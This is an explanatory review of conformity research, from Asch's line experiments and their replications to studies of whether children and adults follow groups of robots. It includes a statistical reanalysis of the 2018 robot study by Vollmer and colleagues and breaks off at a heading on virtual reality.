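# Measuring how far conversational AI shifts people's judgments through conformity pressure

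## What conformity pressure is and how it is measured

Conformity is a change in a person's answer, opinion or action that brings it into line with what others have said or done. Conformity pressure is the part of other people's influence that comes from their agreement with one another, rather than from their arguments or knowledge. Social psychologists have measured it since the early 1950s, mostly with versions of one experiment. Now that robots, chatbots and software agents hold conversations, researchers also study whether machines can exert the same pressure on people, using methods and most of their vocabulary from the studies of human groups.

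### Asch's line experiment

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes a procedure that the American psychologist Solomon Asch designed to set one person against a group over a plain matter of fact. A group of male college students sat in two rows of a classroom, facing two white cards. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of which was the same length as the line on the first card. The students took turns, in seating order, calling out the number of the matching line.

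All but one member of the group were confederates, people who pose as fellow participants and give scripted answers. They left the next-to-last chair empty for the real participant, so he heard all but one of the others' answers before giving his own. They spoke clearly, did not argue with him or act surprised, and avoided looking straight at him. The experimenter wrote down each answer without comment.

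Each session had 18 trials. In the six neutral trials, the confederates answered correctly. The first two trials were neutral because Asch wanted the group to seem trustworthy. In the twelve critical trials, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short.

The main score is the conformity rate, which is the share of critical trials on which the participant gives the confederates' wrong answer, though Asch counted any error on a critical trial, including a choice of the other wrong line. Because people sometimes misjudge the lines without group pressure, a control group of 37 students from a comparable college wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. They erred on 0.7 percent of the critical comparisons, and 35 of them made no errors. Subtracting this baseline from the conformity rate gives net conformity, the part produced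 by group pressure.

Asch's counts suggest that a study needs a control group of people answering alone as its baseline, even though every session includes neutral trials, in which the group answers correctly. Participants who sat with a correct group made 3 errors in 738 neutral judgments, while people answering alone made 6 in 222. These error counts are tiny, but the difference makes sense because a correct group prevents some of the errors people would make by themselves.

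When the group opposed them, 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8 percent of critical trials, or 4.4 out of 12. Net conformity was therefore about 36 percentage points. Participants varied widely. Twenty-nine (24 percent) never yielded, six yielded every time, and the rest fell in between. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, adds that those who started out independent mostly stayed so, and those who started by following the group found it hard to stop.

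Many accounts put Asch's conformity rate at about 32 percent, while others give 36.8. The lower figure comes from an earlier and smaller report, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), in which 50 participants answered correctly on 68 percent of critical trials and 26 percent of the participants never followed the group. The difference is unimportant, since Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, put the margin of error on another of Asch's early results at ten percentage points either way. They also point out that Asch used two different sets of lines, one with seven critical trials out of twelve and one with twelve out of eighteen, so a replication of "the Asch experiment" may use either set.

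A more serious mistake is reading a share of answers as a share of people. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a popular reference page, reports that about 32 percent "of the participants" went along with the group, but that figure is the share of answers. About three quarters of participants went along at least once, and about 95 percent defied the group at least once. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, a survey of 20 textbooks found that 16 mentioned the 75 percent figure and none mentioned the 95 percent figure. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) treats this as one example of a wider habit in social psychology of presenting mixed results as stories of human weakness. That seems fair in Asch's case, since Asch himself wrote that the lines had more force in the experiment than the majority did.

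### What raises and lowers the rate

Asch varied the number of confederates from one to fifteen, with these results:

| Confederates giving the wrong answer | Participants' errors on critical trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Asch concluded that enlarging the majority increases conformity only up to about three people, so many later experimenters have used exactly three confederates. This limit is less certain than the table suggests, because across the American experiments that Bond and Smith pooled, larger majorities produced more conformity, and a straight line fitted the data about as well as curves that level off.

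Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. To test whether this partner helped by being right or merely by disagreeing, Asch then scripted dissenters (confederates who break the group's unanimity) to give wrong answers that differed from the majority's. Disagreement alone weakened the majority's effect, even when the dissenter was plainly wrong. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter a less bad one, the effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter's choice was the worse of the two, errors dropped to 9 percent.

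The protection ended if the partner changed sides. In one series the partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. The partner then joined the majority, and the participants' errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had a partner. If the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

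People generally conform more when a judgment is harder, but Asch never found a judgment so easy that everyone resisted the group. Some participants still followed the group when the lines differed in length by seven inches.

### Why people go along

The usual explanation of conformity distinguishes two kinds of influence, which Deutsch and Gerard defined in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence leads a person to go along with others to meet their expectations, be accepted or avoid standing out. For example, a dinner guest who found a film dull might praise it because everyone else at the table loved it. Informational influence leads a person to take others' answers as evidence of what is true. For example, a traveller in an unfamiliar station might follow the crowd to find the exit, without caring what the crowd thinks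 of him.

A second distinction is whether the person's own view changes. Public compliance means agreeing aloud while privately keeping one's opinion, like an employee who votes for the new company logo in a meeting but still thinks it is ugly. Private acceptance is a change of view that remains when nobody is watching. For example, a student whose classmates all read a poem as ironic may come to read it that way too, even when alone. Normative influence tends to produce compliance and informational influence tends to produce acceptance, but the match is imperfect because someone unsure of the answer may also want to fit in.

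Asch found both kinds when he interviewed his participants. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some saw the lines correctly but gave the wrong answer anyway, because they could not bear to oppose the group openly or because they took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. A few said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. All of them underestimated how often they had gone along, which is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of whether a group influenced them.

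Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences in an experiment with 101 students at New York University. Some sat face to face with three confederates, as in Asch's version. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed what three other participants had chosen but were controlled by the experimenters. Each student judged one series of lines in view and another from memory, with 24 critical trials in all.

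Students made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the group when face to face and 5.9 behind the partitions. Privacy removed only about a sixth of the effect, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of what remained to informational influence. A third version kept the partitions, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest total errors. The average rose to 12.5 errors, more than double, and 7 of these 15 students mentioned a feeling of obligation to the others, compared with none of the students without the group prize. The shared goal created strong normative pressure among people who could not see each other.

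These comparisons rest on 13 to 15 people per condition, and many students behind the partitions did not realise that their answers were anonymous. Later evidence on privacy is mixed. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments that revealed the participant's answer to the group and experiments that hid it, but only 14 of their 133 experiments hid it. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists two newer experiments, from 2010 and 2012, in which people conformed more in public than in private. Hiding the answer probably lowers conformity somewhat, but it clearly does not eliminate it.

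Deutsch and Gerard also found that students made fewer errors when they wrote down their own answer before seeing the group's. Writing it on a signed sheet reduced errors in the face-to-face setting from 7.1 to 2.5. Writing it privately on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial reduced errors behind the partitions from 5.9 to 3.9. Asking people for their answer before and after they see the group's is a natural way to measure a shift, but the first question makes the shift smaller.

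### How well the effect replicates

The broadest evidence on Asch's task comes from Bond and Smith's meta-analysis, which pools the results of 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Of these experiments, 97 were run in the United States. On average, participants made errors on 29 percent of critical trials. Experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines and live confederates averaged 25 percent, well below his own 36.8 percent. The average effect size was 0.92, meaning that people under pressure made more errors than people alone by a little less than one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals differ). Capuano and Chekroun cite a later meta-analysis of 125 studies that found an average effect size of 0.89.

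The effect is thus real and large, but it ranged from 0 to 60 percent across individual experiments. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher among women than men, and higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual. In the American studies, it was lower when the majority belonged to a group the participant did not identify with. Together these factors left much of the variation unexplained, and Bond and Smith suspected that some of the remainder came from participants who saw through the deception. Nearly all the participants were students, and all were at least 17. Psychologists have studied conformity in children separately.

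In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) report one of the largest modern replications. They recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and analysed data from 202. Each participant took the fifth of six seats, with confederates in the rest, and judged ten sets of lines, six of them critical. Participants who were not rewarded for accuracy gave wrong answers on 33 percent of critical trials. A second, randomly assigned group earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer on top of the 20 francs that everyone received, and gave wrong answers on 25 percent. Small payments therefore weakened the effect without removing it. Larger payments might weaken it further, and the difficulty of the task may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader review, rewards reduced conformity on easy questions but increased it on hard ones.

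Their design had no participants who answered alone. Several lines were harder to tell apart than others, and error rates on the critical trials ranged from 10 to 47 percent, so some errors might have occurred without any group. The 33 percent is therefore a conformity rate, not net conformity, and its closeness to Asch's figure is partly luck.

After judging the lines, the same participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. Depending on random assignment, the confederates said yes to the first question and no to the rest, or the reverse. When the confederates supported more power for trade unions, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent who supported it when the confederates were opposed. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

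Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 percent and remark on how close it comes to the result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The line figure is the share of answers that departed from the truth under pressure in one direction. The political figure is the difference between two groups under pressure in opposite directions. If the two pressures were equally strong, each shifted answers by about 19 points from where they would have been. That is still a striking effect for five strangers who offered no arguments. Nobody asked the participants again in private, so it is unknown whether anyone's opinion had really changed. The questions were also general, and many students may have had no firm view on them to begin with.

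### From people to machines

Whether this applies to machines depends on the kind of influence. Informational influence doesn't need a human source. Deutsch and Gerard noted that a person who trusts a measuring instrument may well change a judgment when the instrument gives a different reading, but that this "could hardly be called a normative influence". On that view, people would follow machines to the extent that they think the machines are accurate, but would feel no need to please them.

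The "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1990s, gives a different answer. It holds that when a machine gives social cues, such as speech or turn-taking, people apply the social habits they learned with other people, such as politeness and returning favours. They do this without thinking, even though they will say, if asked, that a computer has no feelings to hurt. If the hypothesis is right, a group of machines that give the same answer should also exert normative pressure. People should go along with the group even when they have no reason to think its answer is more likely to be right than their own, and should do so more when the machines receive their answers than when they don't. The second prediction is the more useful one for telling the two accounts apart. Testing whether people conform less when one machine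 dissents would not distinguish them, since a broken consensus is also weaker evidence.

Conversational AI could exert conformity pressure in person or on a screen. Several robots can take the place of the confederates and answer aloud, as researchers have already tried with adults and children. Several chat agents can also answer the same question on a screen, which is closer to Deutsch and Gerard's setup, with its partitions and lights, than to Asch's classroom. Human studies suggest that the pressure is weaker on a screen but still present. In a 2007 British experiment with 71 students, which Capuano and Chekroun summarise, people conformed less through a computer than face to face, but more than a control group did.

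The third way needs only one chatbot, which tells the user what other people think, for example that most users chose a different answer. Any pressure to fit in comes from the people the chatbot describes, who are absent and may not exist. Bond and Smith left human experiments of this type out of their analysis, so their average of 29 percent can't be used to predict how strongly such a chatbot will affect users.

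## The 2018 experiment in which children followed robots and adults did not

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, Science Robotics, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to replace Asch's confederates with machines. It reported that three small robots led children aged 7 to 9 to misjudge the length of a line. Adults followed a group of people in the same task but did not follow the robots. Researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that younger people conform more to robots, for example in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025).

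The experiment provides fairly strong evidence that people influenced the adults more than the robots did. The robots probably influenced the children, but this is less certain. The evidence is weakest for the difference between children and adults, which gave the paper its title.

### The robots, the participants and the task

The robots were Naos, which are humanoid and 58 centimetres tall. The experimenter called them Snap, Crackle and Pop, and made eye contact with each of them while explaining the task, as if they were participants too. Each robot had its own eye colour and voice pitch, blinked at random and moved its hands slightly. On every trial, the robots turned towards a television screen that showed the lines, paused for about a second and spoke their answers. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half. The researchers programmed these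 looks to add social pressure. Asch's confederates, by contrast, avoided looking straight at the participant.

The lines were the same lengths as Asch's. There were twelve critical trials and six neutral ones, and the participant always answered last. The screen was too narrow to space the lines as far apart as they had been in Asch's classroom, which made them somewhat easier to compare.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory at the University of Plymouth with 60 adults aged 18 to 69, who received £4 each. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to answer alone, 20 to sit with three human confederates and 20 to sit with the three robots. They raised the robots on plastic boxes so that the difference in face height between robot and adult was about the same as it would be between robot and child.

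The second experiment took place in an empty classroom at a local primary school. Of 43 children from two classes, 21 answered alone and 22 sat with the robots. No children sat with human confederates, because children are hard to train as convincing actors.

### What the researchers reported

Vollmer and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, a method for data with two possible outcomes, such as right or wrong. Each coefficient is a difference in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A negative coefficient here means lower accuracy. The standard error measures the coefficient's uncertainty, and z is the coefficient divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen in about one study in twenty if there were no real effect.

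These were the results for the critical trials:

| Group | Coefficient | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with people | −1.64 | 0.30 | −5.46 |
| Adults with robots | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Children with robots | −0.37 | 0.12 | −3.17 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the neutral trials. This is evidence that the robots did not merely distract the children, because distraction should have lowered accuracy on those trials too.

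The researchers also checked which wrong line people chose. Among adults who sat with people, 83 percent of the errors matched the confederates' answer, and among children who sat with robots, 74 percent of the errors matched the robots' answer.

The children agreed with the robots on only 18 percent of critical trials. Most of their answers were correct, and about three quarters of their errors matched the robots' answers. Bower misread this result in Science News, writing that the children "agreed with three-quarters of the robots' unanimous, inaccurate answers".

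That 18 percent does not appear in the paper, but the published statistics are precise enough to recover the number of errors behind them. The researchers' test of whether errors matched the confederates more than half the time fits 48 matching errors out of 65 for the children with robots, and 29 out of 35 for the adults with people. The regression coefficients then give the counts for the other groups. The table below is therefore a reconstruction, not a result that the researchers published:

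| Group | Critical answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults alone | 240 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Adults with robots | 240 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Adults with people | 240 | 35 | 14.6% |
| Children alone | 252 | 34 | 13.5% |
| Children with robots | 264 | 65 | 24.6% |

These counts reproduce all three coefficients, standard errors and z values for the critical trials. The first two rows would swap if the researchers attached the label "robot" to the wrong adult coefficient. The paper contains at least one mistake, listing 28 men and 34 women among its 60 adults. But the order shown here is more plausible, because adults who answered alone then made errors about as rarely as Asch's control group did.

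### How much the children conformed

The children answered about 87 percent of critical trials correctly when alone and 75 percent when they sat with the robots. That is an average of 1.6 errors in 12 trials alone and 3 with the robots.

The children who sat with the robots gave the robots' wrong answer on 48 of 264 critical trials, or 18.2 percent. Net conformity is that rate minus the rate at which children alone chose the same wrong lines, which the paper does not report. Each question had two wrong lines, so the simplest assumption is that half of the 34 errors made by children alone fell on the line the robots chose. That would be 17 of 252 trials, or 6.7 percent, which gives a net conformity of about 11 percentage points.

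The children with robots made 17 errors that did not match the robots, or 6.4 percent of their answers. This is almost exactly the rate expected under the assumption of an even split if the robots added matching errors and left the rest unchanged. But a child who misjudges a line is more likely to pick the wrong line that is closer in length, so the true split may not be even. Net conformity would be 5 points if all the errors that children made alone had fallen on the robots' line, and 18 points if none had.

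The same calculation for adults who sat with people gives about 12 points, so the robots shifted the children about as much as people shifted the adults. Both figures are only about a third of Asch's 36 points. The adults' error rate with people, 14.6 percent, is also well below the 33 percent that Franzen and Mader later found and the 25 percent average that Bond and Smith calculated for experiments with Asch's lines and live confederates. Vollmer and colleagues describe their result as a replication of Asch, but it replicates the direction of the effect and not its size.

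### Whether the children felt group pressure

Vollmer and colleagues interpret the children's errors as normative conformity, which they define as going along with a group when the right answer is clear. The answer was clear to the adults, who made almost no errors alone, but often not to the children. When alone, the children made errors on 13.5 percent of the critical trials, and the coefficient for the neutral trials implies that they got about a quarter of those wrong. (Asch's control group also did worse on the neutral lines than on the critical ones.) A child who is unsure which line matches has good reason to treat three confident answers as evidence, so some of the effect may have been informational conformity.

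The age difference may have little to do with how children see robots. People usually conform more when a judgment is harder, and the task was harder for the children. An experiment could test this explanation by giving adults lines that they misjudge about 13 percent of the time when alone, as the children did. If adults then follow the robots, difficulty is the better explanation.

The experimenter's authority is another possible cause. An adult came to the children's school, told them they were taking an "eye test", wrote their answers on a form and treated the robots as fellow participants. A child might reasonably have followed the robots because this adult seemed to trust them. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their conclusion would still hold, because real robots also belong to people or organisations and may pass on their owners' influence. That is a fair point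 about the risks of putting robots in classrooms, but it does not help to measure conformity pressure, which comes from agreement within a group. We cannot tell whether having three robots mattered without a one-robot condition, in which the robot would have had the same backing from the experimenter but no other robots to agree with.

It is also unclear which of the robots' behaviours mattered, because the experiment combined head turns, blinking and finger movements. The psychologist Paul Harris, whom Bower interviewed, suggested that a robot turning its head towards a child might have more influence than the other two.

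The experiment had no human group for the children, so there is no good comparison for the size of the effect. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an earlier experiment by Walker and Andrade in which 42 percent of children aged 6 to 8 conformed to their classmates. That figure appears to be a share of children, so it can't be compared with the 18 percent of answers in this experiment. Since all the children came from one school and took part on a single day, the result may not hold for children elsewhere.

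### Why 516 answers are not 516 pieces of evidence

The 43 children each gave twelve answers on critical trials, for a total of 516. Answers from the same child can be related, which statisticians call clustering. If one child decided early on to agree with the robots every time, for example, her twelve wrong answers would tell us little about other children. An analysis that treats them as if they came from twelve different children will make the result look more certain than it is.

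The researchers' main text does not explain how the regression handled repeated answers, but the numbers make it fairly clear. If all 516 answers were independent, the difference in log-odds between the two groups of children would be

ln(199/65) − ln(218/34) = −0.74

where each fraction is right answers over wrong ones, first with robots and then alone. Its standard error would be

√(1/199 + 1/65 + 1/218 + 1/34) = 0.23

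The published figures, −0.37 and 0.12, are half of these. Statistical software gives halved values when it codes two groups as +1 and −1, because the coefficient then measures each group's distance from their midpoint. Halving both numbers leaves z at −3.17, and the exact match means that this test almost certainly treated every answer as independent.

The researchers appear to have counted children instead when they calculated statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They put the power at just over 71 percent for a large effect, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. For a difference of half a standard deviation, 43 children would give a power of only a little over a third.

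How much clustering matters depends on the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' answers and 1 if they are identical. With twelve answers per child, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + 11 × intraclass correlation

The 11 is the number of answers per child minus one. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, and z shrinks by the same factor. The next table applies this correction to the children's result, which Vollmer and colleagues did not do:

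| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Independent answers that 516 are worth | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 516 | 3.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 333 | 2.55 |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 246 | 2.19 |
| 0.15 | 2.65 | 195 | 1.95 |
| 0.20 | 3.20 | 161 | 1.77 |
| 0.40 | 5.40 | 96 | 1.36 |

The result stops being significant at an intraclass correlation of about 0.15. Its value in this experiment is unknown, but other experiments suggest it could easily be higher. In Asch's 1951 report, participants erred on 32 percent of critical trials, and about a quarter of participants never erred. If each answer had independently had a 32 percent chance of being wrong, only 1 percent of participants would have made no errors in twelve trials. A correlation of about 0.4 would produce the pattern he found. In Franzen and Mader's experiment, the number of errors varied between participants about twice as much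 as it would by chance, which implies a correlation of at least 0.2.

Those participants were adults responding to people, and children's errors may be more random. A child who misreads a line because her attention wandered may well get the next one right.

Another of the researchers' tests is also less vulnerable to the problem. They compared the robots' effect on critical trials with their effect on neutral trials and found a difference (P = .0009, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference in about one in a thousand studies). Every child answered both kinds of question, so a child who is simply bad at judging lines affects both sides of the comparison. The published statistic for this test does not fit a regression that ignores who gave each answer, so the researchers may have used a model that takes this into account. But that would completely solve the problem only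 if the model also allowed some children to follow the robots more than others.

The effect on children is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Their error rate rose by 11 percentage points. If the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) would run from 4 to 18 points. With a correlation of 0.15 between answers, it runs from about 0 to 22.

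The researchers released every participant's answers with the paper, so anyone could settle much of this by comparing one error score per child or by fitting a model that lets children differ in how much they follow the robots. Nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis.

### Whether age made the difference

The paper's title is based on a significant result in children and a non-significant one in adults. These results alone do not show that the two groups differ, because an effect of the same size can be significant in one sample and not in another. Vollmer and colleagues needed to test the difference between the two effects, which they did not do.

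The published coefficients, 0.26 for adults and −0.37 for children, measure different things and can't be compared directly. The children's coefficient is half the gap between two groups. The adults' coefficient compares the robot group with the average of all three adult groups. The people who sat with human confederates lowered that average, so the coefficient is positive even though adults made more errors with the robots than alone.

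In each experiment, the robot group can be compared directly with the group that answered alone. The difference in log-odds is −1.12 for adults (standard error 0.82) and −0.74 for children (standard error 0.23). The robots roughly tripled the adults' odds of making an error and doubled the children's. On this scale the effect is larger for adults, although the difference between the two effects is well within chance (z = 0.4).

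The comparison is different in percentage points: the robots raised the children's error rate by 11.1 points and the adults' by 1.7. The 9.5-point gap is significant (z = 2.6) if all answers are independent, but not if the intraclass correlation is above 0.07.

Both scales are legitimate. Percentage points matter for deciding whether to put robots in a classroom, because they measure how many extra wrong answers the robots cause. Odds are often a better guide to susceptibility when one group finds the task much harder than the other, but here the adults' odds are very imprecise because they rest on only eight errors in total. If the counts for adults alone and adults with robots are the wrong way round, the case for an age difference is stronger, with a z of 2.2 on the odds scale and 3.5 in percentage points.

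Even a clear difference between children and adults would not show that age caused it. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions within each experiment, but the two experiments also differed in experimenter, place and payment. The children heard only that the study was an eye test, while the adults read that it was about visual discrimination in humans and robots, which explained why the robots were there and may have given the adults a reason to doubt them.

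### What the adult result leaves open

The adult experiment shows that these robots had less influence than people. Adults made 35 errors with people and 6 with robots. The difference remains significant unless the intraclass correlation is above about 0.3 on the odds scale, or 0.45 in percentage points. Vollmer and colleagues see this as a challenge to the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, and it does count against a strong version, in which a group of robots has the same effect as a group of people.

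The experiment does not show that adults are immune to robots. The data fit anything from no effect to an increase in errors of about 4 percentage points, or 7 if each person's answers were as alike as in Asch's experiment. An average can also hide a susceptible minority. If one adult in twenty tended to follow robots, a random group of 20 would contain no such person 36 percent of the time. All six errors in the robot group could have come from a single participant who gave in half the time.

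The adults also faced only one kind of robot and one task, which was so easy that they had little reason to use the robots' answers as information. In Bielefeld University's press release *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that the robots' small size may have made them seem more like equals to the children than to the adults. Adjusting the seats changed where the robots' faces were but not how big the robots looked. Larger robots or harder questions might have influenced the adults more.

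Other experiments give some support to that caution. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes several in which adults did follow robots, including one with questions that had no objectively correct answer. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies but not all.

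## How adults respond to robots and virtual characters that answer wrongly

The adults in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment resisted three robots on a very easy task. Other researchers have tested harder questions, larger groups of robots, groups that mix robots with people, and characters in virtual reality. Adults seem to follow machines mainly when they are unsure of the answer and think the machines might know it. But most of the experiments are small, and several lack the comparison needed to support their conclusions.

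### Lines and verbs

The most informative comparison of robots with people is *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016), which tested 78 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Of the students, 23 sat with four human confederates, 19 sat with four Nao robots (the model that Vollmer and colleagues later used), and 36 answered alone, 18 on each of two tasks. The robots wore different outfits and spoke in the recorded voices of the actors who played the human confederates.

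One task used lines. In the other, each member of the group read out a different verb and gave its past tense, and the confederates always added -ed. For some verbs this is acceptable (dived or dove), but for others it is a plain mistake (runned). Following the group meant picking up a pattern, because the participant's verb differed from the ones the confederates had just answered. These are the shares of answers in which students added -ed:

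| Type of verb | Alone | With robots | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted past tenses | 39% | 43% | 59% |
| Only an irregular past tense | 6% | 11% | 27% |

People added 20 or 21 percentage points, while the robots added 4 or 5, which was not significant. On the easy lines, students made errors on 2 percent of trials alone and 1 percent with the robots.

The people clearly had more influence than the robots, but the robots may still have had some. In the researchers' model of the verb answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the robots' effect includes effects from halving the odds of an -ed answer to tripling them. The model allows for differences between students rather than treating every answer as independent.

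In Beckner and colleagues' study, the human group increased how often students gave its answer by almost the same amount for ambiguous and unambiguous verbs. Students gave that answer more often on the ambiguous verbs, but they also did so when alone. The researchers nevertheless conclude that people conform more when the answer is ambiguous.

The comparison for hard lines has a different problem, a baseline that is probably too high and could hide an effect of the robots. The researchers showed 107 sets of lines to students who were alone, picked the 15 sets that caused the most errors, and used those same students' errors as the baseline. Some sets will have made the list partly because those students happened to do unusually badly on them. The verb results don't have this problem.

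*A peer pressure experiment* had already reported the same pattern (Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues, 2014). Participants conformed to people but not to robots in both the line and verb tasks. The two papers share five authors and a design, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

By contrast, 48 percent of participants in an online experiment by Elson, Derrick and Merino (2022) conformed to robots at least once, according to a summary by Bernotat and colleagues. The 119 participants, aged 19 to 24, judged lines in a simulated video call with seven Nao robots. Only 2 of 37 people in Asch's control group made any errors, so ordinary mistakes probably don't explain this result, unless the lines were harder to judge on a screen or people paid less attention online. Conformity was highest in the first half of the session and then dropped, perhaps because people noticed how often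 the robots were wrong.

### Harder lines and more robots

Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, used six humanoid Sota robots, each 28 centimetres tall. Twenty adults judged lines from nearly two metres away. The lines were 5 to 15 centimetres long and differed by only 1 to 3 millimetres. Each adult did the task three times, once with the robots answering in turn, once with the robots answering in unison, and once alone.

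This experiment hardly tested whether adults conform to robots, although later papers cite it as one in which they did not. The researchers' test of conformity compared the two robot sessions with each other, not with the session in which people answered alone. In a separate comparison of overall accuracy, participants made somewhat more errors when the robots spoke in unison than when they answered alone (P = .07). The analysis also left out two people who had completed at least one session without an error and who may have been the best at resisting the robots.

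Shiomi and Hagita (2019) then varied the number of robots in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, testing 54 adults with two, four or six Sotas on similarly hard line judgments. Participants followed six robots significantly more often than four or two, with no significant difference between two and four. Women followed the robots more than men did.

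No participants in this experiment answered alone, so it can't show how much conformity the smaller groups caused. All participants judged the same kind of lines, so the difficulty of the lines doesn't explain why six robots had more influence. But each combination of group size and gender had only nine people on average, which is too few to establish how conformity grows with the number of robots. The result still suggests that three robots, a common choice based on Asch's work with people, may be too few.

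It is also unclear why six robots would have more influence. Six matching answers are better evidence than two if people think each robot judged the lines for itself, but six robots may also feel more like a crowd. Participants did not report being more influenced by the larger group.

None of these experiments had a one-robot condition either. *Asch Meets HRI*, by Bernotat and colleagues, describes a planned online experiment with industrial robot arms that would include one, comparing one confederate with three and robot confederates with human ones. The paper reports no results.

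### A card game with no obvious answer

The clearest evidence that adults sometimes follow groups of robots comes from *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018). The researchers suspected that participants in earlier studies had ignored the robots because the robots were obviously wrong, so they used a version of Dixit, a game in which players match a word such as "irony" to one of six whimsical pictures.

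Thirty adults played 20 rounds with three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toy robots 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the player chose a card and could then change it before hearing the correct answer. Before making their final choice, a random half of the players saw how many others had chosen each card. The other half saw only the cards. In six critical rounds, all three robots picked the same plausible card, which was different from the player's. The robots said nothing in these rounds, so they could not persuade anyone by arguing.

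Players who saw the robots' choices changed their answers in 29 percent of critical rounds, compared with 6 percent of rounds for players who did not. The 23-percentage-point difference is a good measure of net conformity because it leaves out the changes people make for no particular reason. It is imprecise because each group had 15 players, and the published averages and standard deviations give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 38 points.

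The 29 percent isn't very comparable to the 37 percent that Asch found, though Salomons and colleagues describe the two as similar. Asch's participants contradicted what they could see, while these players swapped one reasonable card for another. In the one critical round where every player had chosen the same card, nobody switched to the robots' choice.

The players' explanations suggest informational influence. When the researchers asked those who had seen the robots' choices whether and why they had changed their answers, 69 percent said that the robots were clever or that a group is more likely to be right. None mentioned peer pressure. But on a separate rating scale, these players reported more pressure than the others, and those who reported more pressure changed their answers more often. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", which would reverse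 this finding, but that is probably a mistake.) As in Asch's interviews, people's accounts of their own motives are only weak evidence.

Players also seemed to lose trust in the robots. Those who switched and turned out to be right followed the robots again in the next critical round 55 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those who switched and turned out to be wrong. These percentages are based on at most 26 switches, and everyone saw the words in the same order, so some of the drop may be due to easier words later in the game.

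*A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate informational from normative influence in a larger experiment with 63 people. Players conformed more when they had more information about the robots' answers, which indicates informational influence. They also conformed more, and reported more pressure, when they knew they were in the minority, which the researchers take as evidence of normative influence.

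The case for normative influence is weaker, because learning that everyone else disagrees with you is also a reason to think you are wrong. A better test would give all players the same information and vary only whether the robots see their final answers.

### One robot among people

In *Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), adults doing Asch's task conformed to a mixed group of people and one robot. This result is compatible with that of Vollmer and colleagues, to whom the title replies. Vollmer and colleagues' adults faced only robots, while these participants also faced people, who can produce conformity by themselves. Bernotat and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that adults conform when "only one" robot is present, which makes it easy to overlook the people in the group.

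When the robot dissented from the majority by giving the correct answer, conformity fell and accuracy rose. A human dissenter had a similar but somewhat stronger effect. A robot may thus be able to protect people from group pressure even if it can't exert much pressure itself. This fits Asch's finding that a dissenter helps by breaking unanimity, which doesn't require the participant to care what the dissenter thinks of them.

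When the robot dissented with a different wrong answer, conformity fell but accuracy did not rise. Asch's task has only three lines, so if fewer people chose the majority's line and no more chose the correct one, more must have chosen the robot's. Some participants therefore probably took the robot's answer seriously, although a small rise in accuracy could also have gone undetected. A dissenting machine used as a safeguard should be tested for its effect on accuracy as well as conformity, because a fall in conformity may only mean that people have moved from one wrong answer to another.

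### Characters in virtual reality

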